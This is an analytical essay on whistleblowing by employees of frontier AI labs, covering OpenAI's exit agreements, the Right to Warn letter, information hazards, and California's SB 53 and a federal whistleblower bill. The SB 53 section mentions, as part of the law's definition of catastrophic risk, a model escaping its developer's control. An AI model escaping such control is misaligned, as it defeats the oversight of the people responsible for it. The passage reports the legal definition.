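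Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August, after his staff had twice spoken to OpenAI's staff and asked for records. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, whether OpenAI had allowed it, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. He gave OpenAI two weeks to answer.

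The second question was well chosen, but the answer would have been hard to interpret. If nobody had ever asked for permission, staff could have had nothing to report, ignored the clause, or been frightened by it. In a letter a week later, Senator Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also questioned whether the federal government would need to step in, according to Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024).

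More than two years after the complaint, no charge, settlement, fine or other outcome at the SEC is public. Kohn told the Post that the agency had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not find out whether it had opened an investigation. A spokesperson told Law360 that the SEC does not comment on whether a submission exists (*SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, 2024). The SEC may have looked and found nothing, dropped the matter, or never begun.

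### Whether this was the cleanest case

On several criteria the complaint is stronger than any other disclosure by insiders at an AI lab in these years. It alleged a breach of an existing law, went to the agency that enforces that law, and came with the contracts attached. The alleged offence was the wording of the contracts themselves, so an official could quickly check it against the rule. A document supporting the claims about GPT-4o or stolen models would only have been evidence of a separate event.

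The complainants also had good reason to expect success, although no penalty against OpenAI has been made public. In 2023 the video game company Activision Blizzard agreed to pay $35 million to settle accusations, including that it made leavers promise to tell it if a regulator contacted them. In January 2024 a unit of JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $18 million over confidentiality agreements with clients. Kohn added in his letter that in its first case of this type the SEC had penalised the engineering company KBR even though KBR agreed to correct its wording and contact the employees affected. OpenAI's reforms in May therefore did not guarantee that it would avoid a penalty.

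It is unclear whether the complainants first objected inside OpenAI. This should count little against them, because the SEC's rule exists so that employees can go directly to the agency. OpenAI's leaders also knew about at least part of the problem, since leavers had been contesting the agreements for months, one of them through a lawyer.

The complaint is weakest on De George's first criterion. A restrictive contract injures nobody by itself. It does harm if it stops a warning that would have prevented an injury, and no one has publicly identified such a warning. The complaint fits Davis's theory more easily, because that theory requires only a wrong and an insider whose work contributes to it. Under that theory, the staff who drafted the papers, sent them out and told colleagues that they followed proper procedure had the clearest duty, rather than the leavers. Leavers who kept the terms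 secret also contributed a little, since their silence helped OpenAI surprise the next person with them.

The former employees who gave the documents to Vox could also be considered the best case. Going to a journalist is harder to justify than going to a regulator, but their evidence was just as good, and OpenAI gave up its main threat within a week, before the complaint reached the SEC. If disclosures are judged by what they achieved, Vox's sources deserve the credit for freeing OpenAI's former staff to speak.

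It is doubtful that the complaint concerned AI risk. The four alleged violations do not depend on what a company makes, as the case against the video game maker Activision shows, and the public letter does not describe a dangerous model, a skipped test or a security flaw. The Post's opening sentence, however, described OpenAI as having barred staff from warning regulators about "the grave risks its technology may pose to humanity". The letter did invoke those risks, and cited a 2023 statement on extinction that Altman had signed. Kohn also asked the SEC to investigate any misconduct that employees had been too intimidated to reveal.

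Even if the complaint had fully succeeded, it would have protected safety warnings only in part. The rule covers communication about possible breaches of securities law, so an employee who thinks a model is dangerous can use it only if the company has also, say, misled its investors about the danger. Kohn recommended an anonymous complaint to the SEC, or to the regulator of commodity markets, as the safest way to raise a concern about AI. That is good advice for a concern about fraud, and because the risk to the employee is low, a duty to report arises fairly easily. But such a complaint is least useful for the dangers that most worried the insiders, because a researcher who fears a lawful but reckless experiment would have trouble presenting it as a breach of the rules these regulators enforce.

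### Staff who signed and kept silent

Most leavers who held equity probably signed. Whether that was excusable depends mainly on what they knew. Someone who merely thought that OpenAI was moving too fast would have added only another opinion to a crowded debate by speaking out, and no plausible duty requires giving up millions of dollars for that. If someone knew of a specific and serious danger that the company was hiding, the money is a much weaker excuse. That person could still have gone to a regulator or spoken to a reporter anonymously, as Vox's sources did. But the contract made no exception for regulators, so a signer who read it literally would have thought that even going to one was forbidden.

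Kenyon holds that people of high standing have a stronger duty to speak because they can do so at less risk. The claim about risk fits OpenAI badly, because the senior and long-serving employees who often had the most to disclose also tended to hold more equity, and so could lose more by speaking.

Having promised to stay silent is a weak reason to do so when the employer obtained the promise by threatening to keep wages it already owed, and a weaker one if silence would hide a danger to the public. It has some force for people whose work depends on trust. One signer, who later worked at METR, wrote in reply to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the agreement had probably had some effect, because labs share confidential information only with people who keep their word. The signer said that fear of losing money had never influenced their decisions, and that it had not occurred to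 them that OpenAI could take back the equity.

The same signer thought other pressures did more to prevent criticism: ordinary confidentiality agreements, the wish to remain a neutral expert, and the informal ways a lab can make life harder for a critic or the critic's friends. This is one person's account, but the signer had no evident reason to defend OpenAI's contracts. The account suggests that the exit agreements caused less of the silence than their harsh terms imply.

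Former employees who went on to evaluate or regulate AI companies are a harder case. The public relied on their judgement of OpenAI without knowing that some might have promised never to criticise it. Another commenter on the post reasonably pointed out that such officials avoid attacking companies anyway, and that many have to give up their shares. But an undisclosed promise not to criticise is still a conflict of interest. Under Davis's theory, a signer who publicly vouched for OpenAI's safety while hiding serious doubts would have been helping to mislead people, and could at least have declined to vouch for it.

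The excuse became much weaker on 23 May 2024. Anyone OpenAI released that day could criticise it without risking their equity, so those who knew of something serious again had a duty to speak. The release changed little for staff who had never left. Kokotajlo told the New York Times, in an article the NZ Herald reprinted, that several of them endorsed the open letter anonymously twelve days later because they feared retaliation. In Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three safety staff whom OpenAI had fired said it was punishing them for being outspoken. If they were right, staff could still lose their jobs for speaking out in October 2026.

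## The Right to Warn letter and the danger of disclosing too much

In late May 2024, OpenAI released most of its former staff from their promises not to criticise it, but their confidentiality agreements stayed in force. They could now call the company reckless but not reveal the internal facts that made them think so. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter asking for the freedom to criticise the labs and to disclose such facts. Some of what a lab keeps secret would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so an insider who meets all of De George's criteria could still do more harm than good by disclosing too much.

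### The letter and its four principles

Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name and six anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed the letter.

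*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* starts from the fact that AI companies know far more than the public about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The companies have only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They also have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would change this. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

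The signatories argued that whistleblower law was little help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. For example, Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India broke only Microsoft and OpenAI's own procedure, and an employee who reports such a breach usually has no statute to rely on. Bullock and Arnold (2025) connect the letter to the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements.

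The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, signatory William Saunders sorted the principles by the kind of information each covers. He counts information about how a company's systems work as trade secrets and intellectual property if it could help another organisation replicate those systems. His category of confidential information is broader, and includes internal discussions and safety work that gives the company no competitive advantage.

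| Principle | What the company would promise | What staff could disclose, on Saunders's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity | Opinions and public facts |
| 2 | To provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Confidential information related to the concern, to those bodies |
| 3 | To support open criticism, including in public, that protects trade secrets | Related confidential information other than trade secrets |
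| 4 | Not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information after other processes have failed | All related confidential information |

The third and fourth principles partly conflict. On Saunders's reading, the third allows staff to take a good deal of confidential information straight to the public, but under the fourth they should first use an adequate process if the company has one. His examples suggest that the two can be reconciled by applying them to different situations. He illustrates the third with employees who post every month about how their safety work is going, "warts and all", and the fourth with an employee who reports a particular concern.

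### Whether the letter is stricter than De George

In the fourth principle, the signatories accept that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should first raise concerns through an adequate process once one exists. An adequate process must be anonymous and must reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. But until a company has such a process, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

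OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline in April 2024. According to *OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some issues may also go to a committee of directors. Staff may also report to government agencies. The hotline falls short of the letter's standard because it does not lead to an independent expert organisation and does not guarantee that the board hears of a report. By that standard, OpenAI's staff could go public without trying the hotline first.

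De George's third criterion is stricter when the internal channels are poor, because it still requires a worker to try them. Which rule is stricter therefore depends on the internal channels the company has built.

| Situation | De George | The letter | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company has an adequate anonymous process | Tell a superior, then go as far as the board | Use the process, which also reaches regulators and independent experts | The letter on outside bodies; De George on telling a superior |
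| The company has only a hotline that its managers run | The same | No internal step required | De George |
| The company has an adequate process, but the danger is days away | In the textbook, go to the board only if possible | Use the process first | The letter |

The last row looks like an oversight. According to EBSCO's reference article on whistleblowing, experts generally accept that employees need not report internally first when somebody is in immediate danger or the employer could use the time to hide evidence. In one of Saunders's examples, the company has 30 days to respond before an employee talks to a reporter. That wait is reasonable if the company skipped a test, but far too long if an attack may happen next week.

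The letter also has a much looser standard for harm than De George, who requires the harm to be serious. Saunders defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in the future, which is true of almost any system.

The letter and De George differ partly because the letter proposes what companies should promise not to punish, while De George asks what a worker may rightly do. A company can sensibly promise not to sue someone who bypassed the board, even if that person should have tried the board first. De George's rule seems better for the insider's own decision. An anonymous report to an outside director usually has little downside, and the lack of an independent expert organisation is not a good reason to skip it.

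### Achiam's objection and OpenAI's reply

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, replied publicly that the signatories were making "a serious error". He thought the spirit of the letter was sensible and that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form. But he argued that releasing a frontier lab's confidential information can be "outright dangerous" even when the intention is good, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will, based on their own judgement". He would have asked only for the freedom to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material.

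This objection holds even if safety staff have good judgement. Suppose 100 employees know a secret that should stay secret, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to release it (invented numbers). The chance that at least one releases it is about 63%. The most alarmed person in the group decides for everyone, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

"Carte blanche" exaggerates what the signatories asked for, since they accepted duties to use an adequate process and to avoid unnecessary disclosure. But at a company without such a process, only the second duty would apply, and each employee would decide which disclosures were necessary. Achiam was right that this is a weak safeguard. An independent organisation would help a great deal, because one body, rather than 100 people separately, would judge whether a concern justified going public.

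OpenAI's official reply was milder. In a statement printed in Android Authority's *AI insiders call for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024), the company agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI had announced the committee only a week earlier, according to VentureBeat. Its own directors and safety leaders ran it, so it wasn't the independent body the signatories wanted. OpenAI also told Android Authority that discussion must not endanger the security of its technology, and that disclosures could reach "bad actors" and harm the United States' lead in AI.

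Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported the reply alongside Sam Altman's long-standing argument that the public should have AI early, so that people can find and correct its flaws. That argument partly supports the signatories, because if outsiders are good at finding flaws in a product, some of them could also help judge whether a company tested it properly.

### How a disclosure can do harm

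Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea that a capable person can develop. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also make it more dangerous, because it can help an adversary find out which of countless possible ways to do harm work best.

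The most obvious danger of disclosing too much about an AI lab is revealing a technical secret that would help a rival build the same model. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that the main recipe for training a model could be explained in a one-hour call, though running the training also takes engineering skill. If he is right, a careless conversation could give away years of research. But few safety complaints need such details. For example, people can understand a complaint that a lab skipped a test without knowing how its model works.

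The letter's third principle protects trade secrets, and OpenAI's policy forbids staff to reveal them except in legally protected disclosures, so the two sides disagree mainly about confidential information that wouldn't help anyone copy a model. Saunders gives the example of a company whose staff openly tell one another that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. Under a broad confidentiality agreement, an employee could not repeat this outside the company, even though it reveals nothing about the technology.

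The information the public may need about a security weakness is often the same information that would help an attacker, and even a vague warning can suggest where to look. Waiting until the company has repaired the flaw makes disclosure much safer.

An insider who warns that a lab is close to AGI can also speed up a race, because, as Bostrom points out, showing that something is possible may encourage others to attempt it. But a company could use this argument to justify hiding almost anything. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guessed that labs typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer, partly because their leaders would fear public backlash and competitors racing harder to catch up. He considered the secrecy itself dangerous because only a few teams and executives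 would know what the newest systems could do.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders accepts that leaders sometimes have good reason for secrecy, but argues that they need a very strong reason to leave legislators uninformed. He notes that most of Congress was not told about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A confidential briefing for legislators is a useful compromise when publicity might make rivals speed up.

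False alarms fall outside Bostrom's definition because the information is false, but they can still do harm by making later warnings less credible. Vague warnings may have a similar effect even when they are correct, because an insider who withholds details to be safe can look just like one who has none.

Achiam's other main worry was that safety staff would lose their colleagues' trust. He wrote that people at the labs had always been free to voice concerns about AGI publicly, with their leaders' support, as long as they did not share confidential information. If safety staff reserved the right to break that rule, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings, and safety staff would then know less about what the company was doing and have fewer chances to stop a dangerous launch.

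His description of the old arrangement was too generous, because OpenAI's exit agreements had also forbidden criticism that contained no confidential information. Amanda Askell of Anthropic also disputed the prediction. People there had invited Askell into launch discussions because they trusted Askell to be reasonable, even though they knew an ethical objection might delay the launch. This is good evidence that colleagues can accept an internal critic, but much weaker evidence that they would accept one who might go to a newspaper.

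Signing the letter evidently did not make Nanda, Saunders or Daniel Ziegler, another signatory, unemployable. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, Nanda still runs a research team at Google DeepMind, and Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic. But signing revealed no secrets, so their careers do not show how a lab would treat someone who had relied on the fourth principle.

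### The signatories' replies

Saunders's examples answer part of Achiam's objection by showing what the principles do not cover. He disapproves of an employee who ignores an existing anonymous process and posts a "Twitter rant" containing intellectual property. He also disapproves of an employee who puts unrelated technical secrets into a whistleblower form hoping they will leak, or who uses a company's openness to attack a manager over something unrelated to the systems they work on.

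He presents public disclosure as a fallback that gives the company a reason to make its other processes fair and responsive. If they are, staff should never need it. Without it, a company could set up a hotline, ignore every report and still insist on silence. This is a persuasive reason for having some fallback, but it does not show that employees should be free to use it before trying the board.

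Some people who sympathised with the letter thought the fourth principle still went too far. Under one alternative, a company would keep the right to dismiss an employee who reveals confidential information, but would promise not to sue them or take their equity. The employee would then risk their job but not their family's savings. This would discourage careless disclosures while still allowing employees to speak out when the danger is grave, though it would do little for those who can't go without the income or whose visa depends on the job.

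Saunders's most useful proposal is that the independent organisation could tell the public it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a named issue. It would still have to keep confidential information safe. This would give the public a judgement from someone who had seen the evidence while revealing almost nothing to rivals. For this to work, people would have to trust the organisation, and the company could not be allowed to choose a friendly one.

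### What the insiders revealed

The disclosures of 2023 to 2025 revealed far less than OpenAI or Achiam feared.

| Disclosure | What it revealed | What it left out | Publicly known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit papers given to Vox | The contracts and related correspondence | Technical secrets | None to the public |
| Jan Leike's resignation statement | His team's shortage of computing power | Figures | None |
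| Daniel Kokotajlo on the GPT-4 test in India | A product, a country and a missing approval | Documents and technical details | None |
| Unnamed sources on GPT-4o | A week of safety tests | Internal documents | None |
| Unnamed sources on the breach of early 2023 | A hacker's theft from a staff forum | The stolen technical details | None |
| Saunders's Senate testimony | Past weaknesses in access controls | Dates and a description of the flaws | None |
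| Aschenbrenner's interview | A major security incident and poor defences | What happened, and how a thief might get in | None |

None of these insiders published model weights, code or training methods. The companies were embarrassed, and OpenAI lost a way to silence former staff, but De George's criteria do not protect a company from the harm of having its own conduct known.

These warnings do not show that disclosure is safe. If Saunders's testimony had encouraged a spy to try OpenAI's access controls, the public would probably not know. The insiders also spoke while confidentiality agreements still bound them and labs could punish leaks. Their restraint shows that a warning can leave out dangerous details, but staff might be less careful under the fourth principle.

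Institutions tend to overstate the damage from leaks. Delmas notes that the US government said Daniel Ellsberg had endangered troops by giving the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but no evidence ever confirmed this. Officials also claimed that China and Russia would seize Snowden's files, which was still unconfirmed when Delmas wrote. But Delmas condemns the Bush administration officials who exposed Valerie Plame as a CIA operative, because they endangered her life to discredit her husband. A general claim that a leak will harm security deserves some scepticism, but a leak that puts an identifiable person at risk needs a much stronger defence.

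The Right to Warn letter left out details, which made its claims harder for outsiders to check. A confidential report to a regulator that included those details would have reduced this problem.

### "Situational Awareness" and the race with China

Aschenbrenner (2024) published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, on the same day as the open letter. The essay is the best test of whether an insider's warning can speed up a race, because in it he urged the United States to win one. He wrote that he had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", meaning talk in San Francisco. That gossip may have included company secrets, since he also complained that researchers were giving them away at parties there.

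In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He compared it to the 20-to-30-year lead in military technology that helped a US-led coalition defeat Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991. He wrote that the United States "must win", but he thought China could catch up by stealing American algorithms and building more power plants and data centres than the United States.

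But he also thought a close race would be the most dangerous outcome. A country two years ahead could spend six months making its systems safer at a critical moment, while a country two months ahead would have no time to spare. He therefore thought better security would help preserve the lead and allow a slower, safer approach. He dismissed an early treaty with China as unrealistic, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it.

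Another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, describes poor security in general terms. Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks, and that anyone could look through the office windows. He called for data centres with no outside connection, strict vetting of staff, and help from the government. A competent spy would have learned little from this about how to get into a particular lab.

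The essay is more dangerous as a way of drawing attention. Aschenbrenner wrote that the "saving grace" was that the Chinese Communist Party probably had not yet grasped the importance of AGI. Telling the world that AGI would decide who dominated it, and that American labs could barely protect the technology, put that advantage at risk. He could reply that he expected China to notice anyway as models improved and spending grew. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom he quotes, had already said that Chinese spies could easily penetrate the labs. Still, a private briefing for US officials would have carried less of this risk.

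The essay reached influential people. Goldman reports that policymakers and national security officials passed it around, and that Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might build superintelligence, links to it in a footnote. None of this shows that any official sped up a programme because of the essay.

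A former strategist in effective altruism, a movement with many members who work on AI safety, told Goldman that talk of a race "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Scott Aaronson worried that people who wanted to accelerate AI regardless of the consequences would use the essay even if Aschenbrenner disagreed with them. This seems the fairest criticism, because officials can easily repeat that America must win while forgetting that the point of winning was to have time to slow down.

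Aschenbrenner's defenders can answer that the race had already begun. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China before he wrote, and an expert on AI governance told Goldman that his ideas were already common wisdom inside the labs. He may also have exaggerated China's part in the race. *How did Leo do* (2026) checked his predictions, largely with the help of an AI model, and one commenter thought he had done well overall except perhaps on China.

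He also had a financial interest in the boom he predicted. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same ideas, and Goldman put the fund at more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. This is a reason to examine his claims about urgency more carefully, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

The essay may have sped up the race a little, but nobody has shown that it did. If it did, the likely cause was its persuasive argument, which Aschenbrenner says he based on no confidential information from OpenAI. Confidentiality rules and the letter's protection for trade secrets would therefore have done little to prevent it. An insider who wants to avoid speeding up a race has to consider how governments and rivals will use the argument, as well as which facts to leave out.

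### Whom to tell, how much, and when

An insider should first tell the smallest group that includes someone who can act and someone who does not benefit from silence. At a lab, that usually means an outside director and, if the concern falls within its powers, a regulator. Where no regulator has the expertise, an independent body that can keep secrets is the next best choice. The press should normally come later, because nobody can take information back once it is public. If news of a capability might speed up a race, a confidential briefing for legislators may achieve as much as an article.

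The amount of detail should depend on the recipient. A regulator may need to see test results or the description of a flaw, but the public usually needs only the name of the system, what the company did or failed to do, the date, and which record would prove it. If any further detail would help somebody copy the model, break into the company or harm a colleague, the insider should share it only with someone who needs it to check the claim and can keep it safe.

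When to disclose depends on whether waiting reduces or increases the danger. A security flaw should stay private while the company is actually repairing it. For other concerns, Saunders's 30 days is a sensible default, but an insider should not wait if people may be hurt sooner or if managers are likely to destroy the evidence.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a lab released a model without finishing testing whether it could help with biological weapons. The researcher can immediately give an outside director and a competent regulator the results so far, including the worst ones. If both do nothing for a month, or if the danger is too urgent to wait, the researcher can tell a reporter which model it was, when the lab released it and which tests were unfinished. The reporter does not need the model's answers about weapons.

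## What the warnings changed and what they cost

De George's fifth criterion is that speaking out is likely to work. Insiders have to estimate this before they speak, so the results can't show whether any of them chose rightly. The results do show how realistic it was to hope for change in 2024, and later insiders can use them to estimate their own chances.

It is hard to know which results to credit to the insiders, because companies and legislators had other reasons to act. The evidence for crediting them is strong if the people who made a change say that insiders prompted it, or if the change reversed a practice within days of its exposure. It is weak if the change merely came after the warnings.

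By this standard, the former employees who gave OpenAI's exit papers to Vox had the clearest success, because the company dropped its main threat within a week. The other effects took longer and have more possible causes.

### Reporting policies at the labs

OpenAI announced its hotline for staff along with WilmerHale's review of the board crisis, before Kokotajlo resigned and the open letter was published. If any insiders deserve credit for the hotline, Murati and Sutskever do, because their complaints started that crisis. OpenAI has since published its policy on raising concerns.

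In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, the company insiders had criticised most, was the only one of seven to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. Public pressure is the most likely reason for the difference, since senators had asked OpenAI about its policy but had mostly not asked its competitors about theirs.

A published policy lets employees compare what a company promises with what it does. But it doesn't stop the company from firing them, and OpenAI fired the three safety staff in October 2026 while its policy was in force. A published policy also doesn't provide the independent outside channel that the open letter asked for.

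### California's two bills

Staff had their best chance to influence the law directly in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on the safety of the largest AI models. According to the San Francisco Public Press, it would have protected nearly everyone who worked on AI, including contractors, advisers and board members, if they reported a risk of serious harm. That September, more than a hundred current and former employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to approve the bill, which OpenAI opposed. Newsom vetoed it that month, after 165 opponents from the industry warned of overreach.

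The veto is a fair test of how much the opinion of lab staff counted compared with that of their employers, and the staff lost. It is weaker evidence about whistleblowing, because the signatories were endorsing a bill and revealed nothing new about any company. Newsom could therefore treat them as one more interest group.

Newsom also commissioned the expert report that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. It was published in June 2025, recommended protecting whistleblowers, and cited the 2024 open letter in discussing them. Wiener says he based his next bill, SB 53, on the report. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The insiders' letter can therefore be traced to a law, though it was one influence among many. Wiener had been working on AI regulation for about two years when SB 53 became law, so he started before the letter appeared, and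 he could have copied whistleblower clauses from aviation or health care laws.

*More on SB 53* gives lab employees more of the credit, even though it argues that the law's whistleblower provisions have serious side effects. It suggests that AI laws so often contain such provisions because the major labs have always considered their work potentially catastrophic, and this belief spread into employee culture and activism. This is only a conjecture, but its writer had no reason to flatter the insiders. MacKenzie's *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption* describes a letter in which campaigners for whistleblowers, who do have such a reason, also say that people inside AI companies helped to push state safeguards forward.

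### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 protects different employees for different kinds of report, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Any employee may tell the authorities about a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, and forbids them to make materially false statements about those risks. If a lab skipped a review that its published plan required, an employee could therefore report it to California's attorney general as a violation of the law, without having to show that anyone was in danger.

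Reports of dangers that break no law have much narrower protection. Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" have it, and the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of the following:

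- give expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Early drafts of the law covered any employee, contractor, officer or board member, the San Francisco Public Press found, and amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed this to staff in safety roles. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis describes an earlier version that protected employees who reported a "critical risk", whatever their duties. The final law also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a reference to outside audits.

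Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies worried about trade secrets and being drawn into public disputes. He thought protecting too many people would lead some of them to abuse the protection. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his staff wouldn't say who had asked for them. Gandhi's concern resembles Achiam's objection to the open letter, but it doesn't apply well to SB 53 because the law protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, who are unlikely to pass trade secrets to a competitor.

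SB 53 seems to protect employees who warn of a catastrophic risk before anybody has been hurt, although the newspaper's harshest criticism is that it mostly protects them only afterward. LawAI says these employees need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, and do not have to wait for harm or be proved right. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the law do involve harm that has already happened, but that definition mainly settles what companies must report and which employees count as safety staff. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, exaggerated when she told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball", but she is right that few people can estimate whether a new kind of accident would injure 40 people or 60. LawAI also expects the threshold to deter employees who have good reasons to speak, and notes that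 New York protects warnings of significant harm to even one person.

The law's best provision may be its rules on internal reports, which require large developers to give safety staff an anonymous channel, update the person who made the report every month, and tell the board every quarter what staff have reported and what the company did about it. OpenAI's directors had nothing like this in 2023. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also credits the law with making employers post notices of these rights at work.

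SB 53 makes speaking up somewhat safer but not much more likely to work. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger if nobody has broken the law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives incident reports, lacks clear powers to make a company change anything. The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, which is trivial for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, although the employee can also sue for damages. Under De George's textbook criteria, the added safety still strengthens the duty to speak, because a lower personal risk can be justified by a smaller chance of success.

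### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five other senators, three of them Democrats. The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is broader than SB 53 in most respects. It covers current and former employees and contractors, and sets no minimum number of deaths. They could report three things:

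1. a violation of federal law connected with AI;
2. a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security;
3. any lapse in security that could let somebody steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

The report could go to a regulator, the attorney general, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else in the company with the authority to deal with it. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back, double the lost pay, and compensation, and no contract could waive these rights.

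The evidence that insiders inspired the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is stronger than for any other law. Senator Chuck Grassley said in June 2025 that AI whistleblowers had come to him and told him "that things aren't right", according to Whistleblower Network News' *Senator*. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, shows that the sponsors justified the bill by citing restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements at AI companies. Grassley's office reported that 22 organisations mentioned the open letter of June 2024 when they wrote in support. But Grassley had worked on whistleblower law for more than twenty years and might have written something similar anyway.

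Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several weaknesses. The most serious is the bill's phrase about failing to respond appropriately, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to show that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. OpenAI, for example, could have answered a complaint in the summer of 2024 by citing its new Safety and Security Committee.

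The bill also doesn't mention equity. Gitau and colleagues note that courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares, which leaves senior employees especially uncertain. SB 53 protects pay and benefits but also doesn't address companies taking back shares. Kokotajlo stood to lose far more in equity than most people could lose in salary while waiting for a court to rule.

Neither law protects someone who goes to the press or posts on social media, which is how most of the well-known warnings reached the public. If both laws had been in force, the insiders of 2023 and 2024 would, on a plain reading, have fared as follows.

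| Disclosure | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's security memo to directors | Doubtful, since theft of a model is not itself one of the listed catastrophic risks | The subject is covered, but an outside director may not count as someone working for the company |
| Leike's public statement about computing power | No | No |
| Kokotajlo's claim about India, made to the *New York Times* | No | No |
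| Saunders's Senate testimony on weak access controls | Doubtful, since he had left and the danger may not qualify | Yes |

Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover public disclosures as well, if reporting to the company or the authorities has failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. Their proposal is close to De George's third criterion, but with exceptions for emergencies and cases where other channels are futile. The proposal would have helped Kokotajlo only if he could show that he had tried the other channels or had reason to think them useless.

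The bill was stalled in committee in January 2026, according to the National Whistleblower Center. In June, Grassley and Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues called the protections' best chance of a vote. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, written later that year, lists the Senate and House versions of the original bill as still pending. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). By early December, there was no sign that the whistleblower protections had become law.

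The coalition that MacKenzie describes feared that Congress would protect whistleblowers in exchange for overriding the states' AI laws, and urged it not to. That trade could leave insiders free to report dangers but remove some of the rules that make their reports useful, such as SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have received shares but lost control. The following April, twelve former employees asked the court in Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief against the plan. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used it to recruit people like them.

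OpenAI changed course on 5 May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The restructuring went ahead in October on terms that both offices accepted. The nonprofit received about a quarter of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's directors, who must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI also got much of what it wanted, including an end to the limits on investors' profits.

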